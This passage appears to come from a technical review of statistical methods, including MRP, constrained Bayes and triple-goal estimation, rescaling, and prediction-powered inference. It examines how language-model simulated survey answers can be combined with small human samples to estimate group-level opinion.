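This fits Hou and Wang's decomposition. The simulated people had the profiles of the human participants, so poststratification had little composition error to remove. Changing how the model answered helped because the error was in the answers. The experiment is weaker evidence of how well MRP would repair a badly skewed set of profiles. It also compared national distributions on 21 questions, so it did not measure whether MRP restored differences between states or other groups.

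Using more detailed profiles of real people doesn't guarantee accurate answers either. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that Pew's simulations with "digital twins" estimated public opinion poorly, especially that of Republicans and Black adults. Hou and Wang report an average error of about 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions.

### MRP fitted only to simulated answers

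MRP weights people and also uses a regression to pool information across groups. But a regression fitted only to simulated answers pulls each group's estimate toward the average simulated answer and contains no information about the human average. If the language model's answers are too high in every country, as Qwen's were, the pooled estimates will also be too high on average.

Pooling also reduces the spread further. Suppose the real country means on a yes/no question have a standard deviation of 8 points and the model's long-run means have one of 4, so k is 0.5. With overall support near 50%, the own-data weight and the spread after pooling depend on how many people the researcher simulates in each country:

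| Simulated people per country | Own-data weight | Spread after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 156 | 0.50 | 2.8 |
| 624 | 0.80 | 3.6 |
| No limit | 1 | 4.0 |

The regression treats variation between the model's replies as sampling error and shrinks the estimates accordingly. Generating more replies undoes this second compression, but the spread only approaches the model's own 4 points and never reaches the real 8. With unlimited replies, the regression no longer pools the estimates, and MRP becomes ordinary poststratification of the model's answers.

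Adding real data about places to the regression doesn't solve the problem. In ordinary MRP, a state's past presidential vote is useful because human answers show how strongly opinion follows that vote. When all the answers are simulated, the regression estimates only how strongly the language model's answers follow it. If the model gives the same answers for a profile in every state, the estimated effect is close to zero, and the real election results add almost nothing.

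A better regression would have the same problem. Hou and Wang point out that two human populations can have the same mix of profiles but different opinions within those profiles. A researcher who has only the population figures and the model's answers would calculate the same estimate for both. Telling the two populations apart requires some answers from real people, or an assumption about what those answers would be.

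## Can estimates be stretched back to the right spread?

Statisticians can restore the spread that partial pooling removes, with only a modest increase in error, because they know how much they removed. Researchers can stretch a language model's country estimates just as easily. But if those estimates poorly distinguish countries with high values from countries with low ones, stretching them makes them less accurate than a single figure used for every country.

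### Ranges, rankings and thresholds

The best estimate for each group can give a misleading picture of the groups as a set. Judkins and Liu (2000), in *Correcting the Bias in the Range of a Statistic Across Small Areas*, explain that a US state at one extreme may get bad publicity or lose funds, a state at the other may gain, and a large range between them leads to calls for action. Thresholds also matter. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026), on poverty maps made from satellite images, gives the example of a village just below the poverty line, which misses out on aid if its estimate is just above it.

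Suppose there are 1,000 groups whose true means have an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 8 points, and each direct estimate has a standard error of 8 points. About 30 groups have a true mean above 65%, but 92 have a direct estimate above that level and only four have a pooled estimate above it. Pooling also distorts rankings when sample sizes differ, because it moves the groups with the smallest samples furthest toward the middle, so they rarely rank first or last even when they should.

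### The constrained Bayes estimate

Thomas Louis proposed a solution for normally distributed data in 1984, and Malay Ghosh extended it to other distributions in 1992. Their method minimizes expected squared error, but only among sets of estimates whose average and spread match what the data lead us to expect for the true means.

A pooled estimate is the expected value of a group's true mean, given the data. The expected squared error of any other estimate is therefore the uncertainty that remains about the true mean, which nobody can reduce without more data, plus the squared distance from the pooled estimate. So the task is to find the set with the required average and spread that lies closest to the pooled estimates. Datta, Ghosh and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian Benchmarking with Applications to Small Area Estimation*, prove that this set correlates perfectly with the pooled estimates.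 Every group's distance from the average is thus multiplied by the same factor, a. With many groups,

a² = 1 + V/S,

where V is the average remaining variance of the true means and S is the variance of the pooled estimates.

In the two-level model, with equal sampling errors, V is (1 − w)A and S is wA, so a² is 1/w. Pooling keeps a fraction w of each direct estimate's distance from the grand mean, and multiplying by 1/√w turns that fraction into √w:

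constrained estimate = √w × y + (1 − √w) × μ.

With A = D = 64, the stretched estimates keep 71% of the direct estimates' distance from the average, compared with 50% under ordinary pooling. A direct estimate of 65% becomes 60.6% instead of 57.5%. Stretching restores the spread to 8 points but raises the typical error from 5.7 to 6.1 points, still well below the direct estimate's 8.

The expected squared error of the constrained estimates is 2A(1 − √w), which is always smaller than that of the direct estimates and never more than twice that of the pooled ones. But it exceeds A when w is below one quarter, which in this example means fewer than about 13 respondents per group. The constrained estimates are then less accurate than giving every group the grand mean.

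A realistic number of extreme groups does not mean that they are the right ones:

| Figures for 1,000 groups | Groups above 65% | Of these, truly above 65% |
|---|---|---|
| True means | 30 | 30 |
| Direct estimates | 92 | 19 |
| Pooled estimates | 4 | 2 |
| Constrained estimates | 30 | 11 |

An official can use the constrained estimates to judge how many districts are in trouble, but using them to choose which districts to help would miss 19 of the 30 and wrongly select 19 others. *Constrained Bayes Estimation in Small Area Models with Functional Measurement Error*, by Torkashvand, Jafari Jozani and Torabi, therefore treats an estimate above a threshold like a positive medical test. It calculates the share of truly high areas that the test detects and the share of positive results that are correct, and applies this to blood pressure in New Zealand.

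When groups differ in size, the common factor a can push a large group's estimate further from the average than its own data suggest. Suppose half the groups have 10 respondents each and half have 624, so their own-data weights are 0.20 and 0.94, and a is 1.32. A large group with a direct estimate of 65% then gets a constrained estimate of 68.7%, even though its own data are very reliable, while a small group with the same direct estimate gets 54.0%. A method that Spjøtvoll and Thomsen published in 1987 instead gives each group the square root of its own weight, so the two groups would get 64.6% and 56.8%.

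### Correcting the range across US states

Judkins and Liu tested both methods on yes/no questions. They first calculated how far the direct estimates overstate the variance between states. With n respondents per state and an explained share of η², the relative excess is

(1 − η²)/(nη²).

The explained share for US unemployment in 1993 was only 0.003, so even with 1,000 respondents in every state, direct estimates would overstate the variance between states by a third.

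In simulations with 50 states and 30 respondents in each, the range of the direct estimates was always too wide and the range of the pooled estimates was always too narrow. The two corrected methods came much closer to the true range and gave almost the same results as each other in most conditions. But all the methods failed when states hardly differed. Judkins and Liu concluded that 30 respondents per state are too few unless there is good reason to expect an explained share of at least 0.015, which is large for differences between states.

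They then applied the constrained method to errors in the US labour force survey. Between 1978 and 1981, more experienced interviewers had questioned some respondents again and settled any discrepancies with them. The comparison suggested that the original interviews understated unemployment by 32% in Washington, DC, and overstated it by 9% in New Mexico, a range of 41 percentage points. Pooling reduced the range to 15 points, and the constrained estimates widened it to 21. New Jersey, with 3,839 people in the comparison, also replaced Washington as the most extreme place, because Washington had only 678 and its estimate moved a long way toward the average.

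### Triple-goal estimates

The constrained Bayes method corrects the average and the variance but not the shape of the distribution. If a few districts are very poor and the rest are similar, estimates with the right variance can still give the wrong number of very poor districts. In *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, Shen and Louis (1998) wanted one set of estimates that would do well on each group's value, the groups' ranks and the whole distribution.

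Their method first estimates the distribution of the true means by averaging the probability distributions for each group's mean, so a group with an uncertain mean contributes to a wide range of values. It then orders the groups by expected rank, which is a group's average rank over all the plausible sets of true means. Finally, it gives the jth-lowest of m groups the value at percentile 100(j − ½)/m of the estimated distribution. Five groups would get the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles. If the distribution is normal with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 8 points, these are 39.7%, 45.8%, 50%, 54.2% and 60.3%.

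When the groups have equal sampling errors and normally distributed means, triple-goal estimates are close to the constrained Bayes estimates. The extra work is worthwhile when sample sizes vary or the distribution is skewed. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006), in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, acknowledge that no single set is best for all three purposes, but recommend the compromise because reporting one set makes results easier to communicate and more credible. Bonnéry, Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to US state unemployment rates. A statistical office would have trouble explaining why it published one rate for a state's own use and another for the national ranking.

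### Benchmarking fixes totals

Statistical offices often benchmark small-area estimates, which means adjusting them to add up to a national figure that can be estimated reliably from the full sample. Benchmarking protects against errors in the model and, as Datta and colleagues note, can be necessary to persuade legislators to trust the estimates, but it isn't intended to correct their spread.

The simplest version of benchmarking adds the same constant to every group, which leaves the differences between groups unchanged. Steorts and Ghosh (2013), in *On Estimation of Mean Squared Errors of Benchmarked Empirical Bayes Estimators*, show that the resulting increase in squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number of areas, m, grows, provided a few large areas do not dominate the total.

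A more common version multiplies every estimate by the ratio of the reliable total to the model's total. This changes the spread, but only by accident. In the US Census Bureau's estimates of child poverty by state, the model's national average for 1999 was 14.9%, compared with 15.9% in the survey, so multiplying would have widened the gaps between states by about 7%. For 2000, the model's average was 15.4%, compared with 14.6% in the survey, so multiplying would have narrowed the gaps by 5%. Datta and colleagues calculated that the gaps needed to grow by 14% for 1999 and 11% for 2000. Over six years, the factor they calculated for widening the gaps ranged from 1.07 to 1.14, which implies that the pooled estimates had kept 88% to 93% of the spread. The loss was small because the model had good predictors, including tax data.

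The same authors extended benchmarking to correct the average and the spread together. Their estimate is

reliable average + a × (pooled estimate − average pooled estimate).

A researcher could also apply this formula to a language model's estimates. In the norms study, adding a constant would remove the models' overall harshness, but multiplying would be dangerous because the scale runs from −2.5 to 2.5. If a model's average were −0.1 and the true average 0.2, every estimate would be multiplied by −2, which would double the differences between societies and reverse their order.

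### Stretching a language model's estimates

Once a constant has corrected the overall level, the squared error of a set of estimates, relative to that of giving every country the true average, is

1 + k² − 2kr.

Stretching the estimates changes k but not r. The error is lowest at k = r, where it equals 1 − r². At full spread (k = 1), the error is 2(1 − r), which is below 1 only if r exceeds 0.5. The table applies the formula to Eriksson and colleagues' average figures for everyday norms and to Wang's medians for Qwen.

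| Estimates | k | r | Error as given | Error at k = 1 | Error at k = r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 1.52 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 1.34 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, country and basic demographics | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, full profile | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.81 |

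For the four large models, restoring the full spread would make the estimates much less accurate than using one figure for all societies. Their error is lowest when the estimates are moved even closer together, to 55% of their current distances for GPT-5. Correcting for noise in the survey and the replies does not change this, since no model's average r then exceeds 0.40. Stretching the estimates from Qwen with the short profile by a factor of about 2.4, which makes k equal to r, would make them more accurate. Stretching them by 4.5, to the full spread, would make them less accurate than leaving them unchanged.

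These figures are rough, because the error calculated from averages is not the error on a typical question. They also average over large differences between questions. GPT-5's r was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, so estimates with the full spread would be useful for those two behaviours but for none of the other 13. With the full profile, Qwen's r exceeded 0.5 on 20 of the 42 questions. On the question about gay rights, it ranked the countries backwards, with an r of −0.82. Stretching its estimates from a k of 0.28 to the full spread would raise the relative error on that question from 1.5 to 3.6.

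Stretching would work better for estimates of attitudes to AI in the European Union. In the study by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had correlations of 0.60 to 0.73 on all three scores. At full spread, their relative errors would be 0.54 to 0.80, so a researcher could restore a realistic spread and still have less error than by using a single figure for every group.

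However, beating a single figure is a low standard. Wang's average of neighbouring countries had a median r of 0.55. With the best scaling, that gives a relative error of 0.70, about the same as Qwen's 0.73.

### Lessons from satellite wealth maps

Researchers who predict wealth from satellite images also get shrunken estimates. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) trained a neural network on images of about 69,000 surveyed places in 30 African countries to predict each place's score on a wealth index from 0 to 100. The predictions were too high for poor places and too low for rich ones, rising by only 0.79 points for each additional point of actual wealth.

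This slope equals k × r, and in a well-made estimate k equals r, so the slope should be r². The predictions explained 74% to 76% of the variation in wealth, so a slope of 0.79 is close to what the most accurate predictions would have. That slope becomes a problem when someone uses the map to evaluate an aid project. If the project raised wealth by 10 points in many villages, the errors for individual villages would largely cancel out, but the shrinkage would not, and the map would show a gain of 7.9 points.

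To correct this, Pettersson and colleagues fitted a line to places the network had not trained on,

prediction = slope × real wealth + constant,

and solved it for real wealth. Dividing by the slope, k × r, changes the spread ratio from k to 1/r, which is more than the full spread. Direct survey estimates have this property as well. The relative squared error becomes 1/r² − 1, which is tolerable for satellite maps and disastrous for weak predictions:

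| Estimates | r | Lowest error (k = r) | Right spread (k = 1) | Right average response to real differences (k = 1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite predictions | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, country and basic demographics | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5, everyday norms | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.46 | 12.7 |

The choice of target hardly matters when r is high, but with GPT-5's lower r, a correction that works well for wealth maps would produce errors almost 13 times as large as those from using a single figure for every group.

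Changing how the network trains has a drawback too. Pettersson and colleagues also used a method that penalises the network for its bias in whichever fifth of the wealth distribution it predicts worst. The slope rose to 0.99, but the share of variation explained fell to between 67% and 70%.

They had more success with averages for administrative regions. A second correction, based on Tweedie's formula, moves each prediction by an amount that depends on how common predictions of that size are. It raised the slope for regional averages from 0.83 to 0.90 and reduced their average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. Spread and accuracy can improve together here because averaging many places removes much of the random error, so shrinkage that suits a single place is too strong for a region. However, the formula as published would pull normally distributed predictions closer together, so anyone using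 it elsewhere should first check that it spreads predictions out.

### What human data the stretch needs

Correcting the level requires only the average over all countries, which a modest survey can estimate well. Restoring the spread also requires knowing how much countries really differ on that question. Sampling error inflates the spread of direct estimates, so stretching the model's answers to match that spread would make them too spread out, by 41% in the running example.

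Subtracting the sampling variance solves this, but the result is imprecise when there are few countries. With 39 respondents in each of 30 countries, the estimated variance between countries would be 64 with a standard error of 34, or a spread of 8 points, give or take 2. With 10 countries, the standard error would be 60, so the survey would be almost no use for estimating the right spread. Past data can help if the spread is stable over time, as YouGov assumes for British constituencies.

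To minimise the error, a researcher needs to estimate r/k, the slope from regressing the human means on the model's estimates. Sampling error in the human means does not bias this slope but makes it less precise. For a model with Qwen's k of 0.22 and r of 0.52, the slope is 2.4, and its standard error with the same 30 small samples would be about 1.1. With an error that large, the data would barely show whether the estimates should be stretched (a slope above 1) or squeezed (a slope below 1). Even perfect surveys in all 30 countries would only reduce the standard error to 0.7, because the main limit is the number of countries.

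These data cannot come from the model's own answers, and the adjustment by Abels and colleagues cannot replace them because it changes only the variation within countries.

### Does the factor transfer?

One question in 30 countries gives too little information to estimate the factor reliably, so a researcher would want to estimate it from many questions and apply it to new ones. This is risky because r varies. A factor that suits kissing would exaggerate GPT-5's nearly useless estimates for talking, and no positive factor can fix a backwards ranking of countries. Wang's experiment with labelled scales suggests correcting the prompt first, since the labels removed most of the reversals.

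The factor also depends on the prompt. When Eriksson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 about 16 societies in English, its k was 0.41, so reaching the full spread would take a factor of 2.4. When they asked in the local languages, its k was 0.82. Applying the English factor to those estimates would make the differences twice as large as the real ones, and with an r of 0.29, the error would be almost four times that of using a single figure for every society. The factor changes with the number of replies too. On a subset of scenarios, GPT-5.4 would need a factor of 1.5 with two replies per estimate and 1.9 with five.

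Compression also differs between groups of countries. GPT-5 reproduced 38% of Asian societies' departures from the international average and 25% of Western ones. Multiplying all the departures by a factor that restored the Asian ones to full size on average would leave the Western ones at about two thirds of their full size. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same procedure would leave Latin American departures at 55%. Survey noise may explain part of these differences. The satellite study does not show whether a correction works in new countries, because Pettersson and colleagues split the places at random, so data from the same countries were used to learn the correction and to test it.

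Within one country, a small human sample can remove much of the error. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a correction learned from a small amount of real data reduced the error for sex-by-age groups by about 70% on data not used for the correction. That figure covers total error, so it does not show how much of the gain came from a better spread.

A scaling factor learned from differences between societies may be useless for changes over time. Eriksson and colleagues compared the norms survey with one from about twenty years earlier, in 26 societies, and asked the models to estimate the norms in both periods. Averaged over societies, GPT-5's estimated changes varied about half as much across scenarios as the measured ones, a compression similar to that in its estimated differences between societies. Doubling the estimated changes would give them about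 the right spread but would not improve their correlation with the measured changes, which was only 0.24. Without the scenarios about listening to music on headphones, which became much more common in those years, the correlation was −0.08. GPT-5 predicted the direction of change correctly for only 52% of scenarios, while always predicting that norms had become more permissive would have been right for 56%.

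For some tasks, estimates need to be shrunk instead of stretched. Hou and Wang report that GPT-4's forecasts of experimental effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the observed effects, but the slope of observed effects on forecasts was only 0.56. The forecasts therefore varied about 1.5 times as much as the observed effects. Multiplying them by 0.56 would reduce their relative squared error from about 0.72 to 0.28. This is a much larger improvement than any rescaling of the country estimates could achieve, because the forecasts were already highly correlated with the observed effects.

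## What is gained by pooling model answers with a small human survey?

A small human survey can correct the overall level of a language model's estimates and show how far to trust the differences it estimates between groups. The benefit depends on how the researcher combines the two sources. In a preregistered comparison on Korean data, simulated answers made estimates worse when used as fixed starting values for unsurveyed groups, but the same answers improved estimates when used as a predictor in a partial-pooling model. For groups that the survey does reach, a language model would restore very little of the lost spread between groups if it ranked countries as poorly as most models tested so far.

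### Prior, correction or covariate

Suppose a language model puts support for a policy at 50% in group A, 54% in group B and 58% in group C. A large survey finds 30% in A and 40% in B, but nobody has surveyed C.

One option is to treat each of the model's figures as a prior, a starting estimate that the group's own survey answers then update. For yes/no questions, the usual method is the beta-binomial model. If y of a group's n respondents say yes and the model's figure is p, the estimate is

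(y + κp)/(n + κ),

where κ is the number of respondents that the model's figure counts for. This is partial pooling with the model's figure in place of the grand mean, and the own-data weight is n/(n + κ). In group C, y and n are both zero, so the estimate is simply p, or 58%. Neither κ nor the answers from A and B can change it.

Where there are respondents, κ matters a great deal. Hou and Wang show why it is a mistake to give the model's figure a large weight just because generating thousands of answers is cheap. In their example, a survey estimate has a standard error of 5 points, and a simulated one has a standard error of 1 point and a bias of 10 points. The best combination gives the simulated figure a weight of 20%, whereas weighting by standard errors alone would give it 96%.

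A second option is to estimate the model's bias and subtract it. The model is 20 points too high in A and 14 points too high in B, or 17 on average, so the corrected figure for C is 41%. But subtracting the same amount from every group leaves the gaps unchanged, so C is still only 4 points above B, and the spread ratio k is the same. Giving each group its own shift would change the gaps, but subtracting a group's observed error from the model's figure returns the group's direct estimate, with all its sampling error. C also has no observed error to subtract.

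The third option is to use the model's figures as a covariate and predict the survey figures from them in a regression. A and B differ by 4 points in the model's figures and by 10 points among people, so the coefficient is 2.5 and the prediction for C is 50%. Two groups are far too few to estimate a coefficient, but with more groups a partial-pooling model can estimate one and still use each group's responses to adjust its estimate away from the prediction. This is Fay and Herriot's method with the language model's figure as a predictor. The coefficient rescales the model's differences to fit the survey. If the model's figures are unrelated to the survey's, the coefficient will tend to be close to zero, and the result is ordinary pooling.

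### A test on Korean media use

Kim compared all three options in November 2026, using the Korea Media Panel Survey. The 2024 sample had 8,675 people, divided into 14 cells by sex and seven age bands. Respondents reported whether they used services such as YouTube, messaging apps and paid content. The main results cover the six services that were also in the 2023 survey. The simulated answers came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, a Korean model made by LG, each answering as about 8,000 personas.

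Kim drew 200 random samples of each size (50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 respondents), applied the same ten estimation methods to every sample, and calculated the average distance between the estimates and the full survey's figures. In a separate test, Kim left one cell out of the sample at a time and scored only the estimate for the missing cell. The methods and the rule for comparing them were fixed in advance. One method counted as better than another only if the middle 95% of the differences between them lay entirely on one side of zero.

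When the sample covered every cell, the simulated answers added little. With 50 respondents, or fewer than four per cell, direct estimates were off by 13.0 points on average and MRP by 8.8. With 800, the errors were 4.7 and 3.0 points. Kim estimated that MRP with 100 respondents was as accurate as direct estimation with about 384. The best bias correction, which used EXAONE's answers, was as accurate as MRP when both had 50 respondents, but its error was still 6.8 points with 800. It assumed that the model's bias changed linearly with age, and adding respondents cannot remove the error where the bias departs from that line. When EXAONE's answers were used as a prior, the error fell from 10.3 to 3.6 points as the sample grew, but it was higher than MRP's at every sample size.

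### Cells without respondents

The methods differed much more for missing cells. The table gives the average error in percentage points. Some entries for the stronger MRP and the covariate models come from combining Kim's published errors and differences.

| Method | 50 respondents | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample's overall average | 13.7 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| EXAONE as a fixed prior | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
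| EXAONE with bias correction | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Stronger MRP (exploratory) | 9.9 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| MRP with EXAONE as a covariate (exploratory) | 10.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| MRP with Gemini as a covariate (exploratory) | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

The fixed prior's error does not change with the sample size, as the formula implies. It was also higher than the error from giving the missing cell the average of the whole sample. The size of the error depends on the prior's source. When Kim used the 2023 survey's figures instead, the error for missing cells was 3.7 points at every sample size, which no other method in the table matched with fewer than 800 respondents. But that survey had about 9,700 respondents, and few researchers have such a source.

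Correcting the 2023 figures for bias made them worse with 100 respondents (5.6 points) and slightly better with 800 (3.3 points). The correction has its own sampling error, so it helps only when the bias is large compared with that error. The simulated answers had a large bias, and correcting them helped at every sample size.

With 50 respondents, the corrected EXAONE figures beat MRP by 1.6 points on average and had the lower error in 92.5% of the draws. This did not meet the registered rule, and MRP was clearly better with 400 or more respondents. Kim had predicted that simulated answers would beat both MRP and a simpler pooling model on missing cells. They won 10 of 40 comparisons and lost 22. All ten wins were over the simpler model, which can only pull a missing cell toward the overall average.

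This test was unfair to the simulated answers because the personas included nobody under 19, and real 19-year-olds made up only 15.5% of the people in the two teenage cells. Without those cells, the corrected figures beat MRP by 2.5 points with 50 respondents, which passed the rule. Kim then built a stronger MRP model that shares information between neighbouring age bands and lets the effect of age differ between men and women. The lead over this model was only 1.0 point, which did not pass. A researcher would probably do better to improve the statistical model before adding simulated answers.

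### Simulated answers as a covariate

Kim's hybrid model adds one term to the MRP regression:

logit(p) = α + β × sex + u_age + γ(s − s̄),

where p is the share of a cell that uses the service, u_age is the partially pooled effect of the age band, s is the logit of the simulated share, and s̄ is the average of s over the cells. If γ is zero, this is ordinary MRP. A missing cell still has a value of s, so it benefits from what the other cells show about the relation between simulated and real differences.

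The hybrid with Gemini's answers reduced MRP's error on missing cells by 2.75 points with 50 respondents and by 0.93 points with 800, and the improvement passed the rule at every sample size. It was also more accurate than the stronger MRP model, by 1.5 points with 50 respondents and 0.6 points with 400. When the sample covered all the cells, the hybrid's gain over ordinary MRP was 1.7 points with 50 respondents and did not pass the rule for larger samples. EXAONE's answers helped much less, and on missing cells the hybrid that used them was slightly less accurate than the stronger MRP model.

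These results are exploratory, because Kim designed the hybrid after seeing the main results. They also depend heavily on the language model. Before any adjustment, the two models' errors were similar, at 13.7 points for Gemini and 14.4 for EXAONE. Gemini's answers were less accurate than EXAONE's after bias correction, but much more useful as a covariate. Kim's explanation is that the regression sets the level and scale, so the covariate contributes only the pattern of differences between cells. If so, a researcher should choose a model for its pattern correlation r rather than for how close its raw figures are to the survey's.

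To guard against useless simulated answers, the hybrid uses a prior on γ centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. In Kim's simulations with small samples, an uninformative source raised the error by at most about 0.3 points under this prior, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 points under one twice as wide. The prior would be too restrictive for some country estimates. To make the best use of Qwen's figures from the short profile, γ would have to be about 2.4, nearly five prior standard deviations from zero. Anyone applying the method to such compressed figures should first rescale them or widen the prior.

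Leaving out one cell is also an easier test than estimating a country that nobody has surveyed. If women in their twenties are missing, the sample still contains men in their twenties, whose media habits are probably similar. Kim did not test leaving out a whole age band.

### Overconfident intervals

None of the methods for which Kim calculated 95% intervals reached 95% coverage. When every cell was in the sample, MRP's intervals contained the full survey's figure 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. Coverage fell because the extra data narrowed the intervals without removing the errors caused by the model's simplifications. For cells where almost everyone or almost no one used a service, coverage was 68% with 100 respondents. When Kim used the 2024 sample to estimate the 2025 figures, MRP's coverage fell from 69% with 50 respondents to 52% with 800.

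Adding the simulated answers as a covariate did not fix this, since coverage was 80% to 89% when every cell was in the sample. When Gemini's answers were used as a fixed prior for missing cells, coverage was only 53% to 56%. Part of the shortfall may be because MRP estimated unweighted shares and Kim compared them with weighted ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

Kim attached the simulated answers to groups. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, attaches them to individuals. The language model predicts an answer for each of n survey respondents and for M other people from the same population, for whom the researcher has only a profile. The estimate is

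(1/n) Σ (Y − λf) + (λ/M) Σ f,

where Y is a respondent's real answer, f is the predicted answer, and λ sets how much the predictions count. The first sum runs over the respondents and the second over the other people. If λ is 0, this is the ordinary survey average. If λ is 1, it is the average prediction plus the average error that the respondents reveal. For any fixed λ, a bias in the predictions affects both sums equally and cancels out, so the estimate is right on average even if the model is badly wrong.

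Hou and Wang work through a case with 100 respondents and 900 other profiles. The answers have a variance of 0.25, and the predictions have a variance of 0.09 and a covariance of 0.09 with the answers. The best λ is 0.90. It lowers the variance of the estimate from 0.00250 to 0.00169, which is what about 148 respondents would give without the predictions. Generating more answers for the same 900 profiles would not raise that number, because the number of different people in the second sum sets the limit.

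The numbers in this example imply a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and real answers, which is very high for individual opinions. With unlimited profiles, n respondents are worth

n/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is that correlation. At 0.6, 100 respondents would be worth 156. In Wang's study, the average correlation within countries was 0.03 for the simulated answers, at which 100 respondents would be worth 100.1. The regression on five background variables had a median correlation of 0.21, which would make them worth 105. A model can therefore hold useful information about which countries score high and still be almost worthless for this kind of correction within each country.

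Li and Ignatiadis (2025) point out in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* that even a perfect prediction from people's profiles can't account for disagreement among people with the same profile. Only more respondents can average out that disagreement.

### Dividing the human answers between training and correction

The gains in real surveys have been small. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, simulated answers to three questions from US surveys, about daily energy intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. They used four older or smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, and corrected the results with 100 human answers. Before the correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on how the researchers generated the answers. After it, with λ chosen to minimise the variance, the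 error was 3% to 5%.

Most of that improvement came from the human answers. An average of 100 real answers is unbiased without a model, and the chosen values of λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the estimates made little use of the simulated answers. The model can add precision. Averaged over the three questions, it made estimates from 100 respondents as precise as estimates from about 101 to 107 respondents without a model, and the best single result was equivalent to 114. When the researchers fixed λ at 1, the model reduced precision, and the 100 respondents were equivalent to only 57 to 68 on average.

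*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) similarly describes the gains from tuned corrections as often small or negligible in practice. When the sample is small, having to choose λ also reduces the gain. Krsteski and colleagues therefore warn in the 2026 version of their paper that the gain is not guaranteed if the predictions correlate only weakly with the answers.

Researchers can also train the model on human answers, but they can't use the same answers to correct its predictions. The model would predict those people better than it predicts others, so the correction would underestimate its errors. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers to the food question in different ways and found the lowest error with 200 for training and 800 for correction. Larger shares for training made the correction slightly more efficient, but they raised the error and made the results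 less stable.

The study is good evidence against using most of the survey answers for training, but weaker evidence that any should be used that way. The gains in efficiency were at most about 2%, apparently relative to the respondents left for the correction. If all 1,000 answers could have gone into a plain survey average, setting aside 200 for training would require a 25% gain on the remaining 800 to match that average's precision. Training on older surveys avoids this loss, because those answers could not have counted toward the new estimate.

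When a questionnaire has many questions, the human answers don't need to be spread evenly across them. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) propose asking more people the questions on which the model's answers are least informative. But nobody knows which questions those are before the survey begins.

### Corrections for many groups

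A correction that fixes the national average can still leave errors in the estimates for groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everyone in the food survey, the error fell in six of the seven subgroups they examined, but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% among women.

Correcting every group separately avoids this problem but brings back the sampling error. With 39 respondents in a group and a standard error of 8 points, even predictions that correlate at 0.6 with the human answers would lower the standard error only to 6.4. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that averaging the corrections across groups causes bias whenever the model's errors differ between groups. They also prove that in large samples, rescaling the predictions with a straight line learned from other groups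 gains nothing over choosing λ within the group, because the variance depends only on the correlation between predictions and answers, which a straight line can't change. Data from other groups help only if they reveal a curved relation, for example if predicted scores of 7 and 9 go with the same human answer.

That result applies to methods that keep each group's estimate unbiased. Shrinkage accepts some bias in exchange for a smaller total error, and two methods add it after the correction. Li and Ignatiadis first correct each group's average with its own respondents and then pull the result toward the model's average prediction for the group:

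estimate = w × corrected average + (1 − w) × average prediction,

where w is ω/(ω + variance of the corrected average). The data determine ω, which is the same for every group and plays the role of A. If the model predicts the groups well, ω is small and the pull is strong.

They tested this on average product ratings in Amazon reviews, with the small language model BERT predicting each rating from the text. The correction alone reduced the squared error of the ordinary averages by 56%, and adding shrinkage increased the reduction to 65%. With a version of BERT trained for the task, the reductions were 74% and 86%. The gains for surveys are likely to be smaller, because predicting an opinion from a demographic profile is much harder than predicting a rating from a review.

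The method also has a weakness when country estimates are compressed, because it pulls toward the model's raw figures without applying a coefficient or adjusting their level. In the running example, where A and D are both 64, pulling toward figures as poor as GPT-5's for everyday norms (k = 0.49, r = 0.27) would give a typical error of 5.6 points if their overall average were right. If that average were off by 4 points, the error would be 5.9, worse than the 5.7 from ignoring the model and pulling toward the survey's own average.

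*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) avoids this by fitting a Fay-Herriot model to the corrected group averages. The language model's predictions for individuals reduce the sampling variance D, and its figure for each group can serve as a covariate, which reduces the unexplained variance A. The covariate matters most in the smallest groups. In tests on performance scores for AI systems, the method was more accurate than correction alone, and its intervals had close to the stated coverage.

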